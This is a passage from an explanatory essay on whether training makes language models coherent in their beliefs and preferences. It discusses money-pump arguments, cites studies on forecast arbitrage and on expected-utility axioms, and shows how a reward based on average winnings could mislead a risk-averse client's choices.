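There is also evidence that training can reduce incoherence without targeting it. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts and found that it became less open to arbitrage. Across the fifteen models tested by Andrews and Sarkar, more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar also suggest training for coherence directly, using the largest guaranteed profit as the signal, which doesn't require knowing what eventually happened. *Understanding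 as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes bounded Dutch books as a training objective. For preferences, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility.

The strongest opposing argument is that an agent can avoid losses without maximising expected utility. The plan-keeping agent still prefers A to B and D to C, but the trader can't profit from it. A company that discovers a pump could keep plans in the transcript, show the model all the trades at once or cap the fees, any of which may be cheaper than changing the model's preferences. The forum post *there are no coherence theorems* points out that the standard theorem behind expected utility doesn't mention exploitation. Money-pump arguments provide the link between the two, so the link depends on their premises.

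The pressure may also be weak, because few people will offer a model a series of trades built around its particular inconsistencies, and ordinary bad decisions probably cost companies far more. Not all models become more consistent as they improve. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Ajayi and colleagues that found models' preferences were still substantially incoherent, which puts the 2025 finding in doubt.

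Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models were more rational in their beliefs but more like people in their preferences, so the two sides may be right about different things. One possible reason is that forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, so training on accuracy tends to make probabilities coherent, whereas no outcome can show whether a person should prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000.

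A developer could create a check by rewarding the model for its average winnings. This would push it towards taking B and D, which satisfies expected utility, but only with a utility function that has no dislike of risk. Traders could no longer pump the model in this way, but it would regularly choose the wrong gamble for a client who much preferred the certain $3,000.
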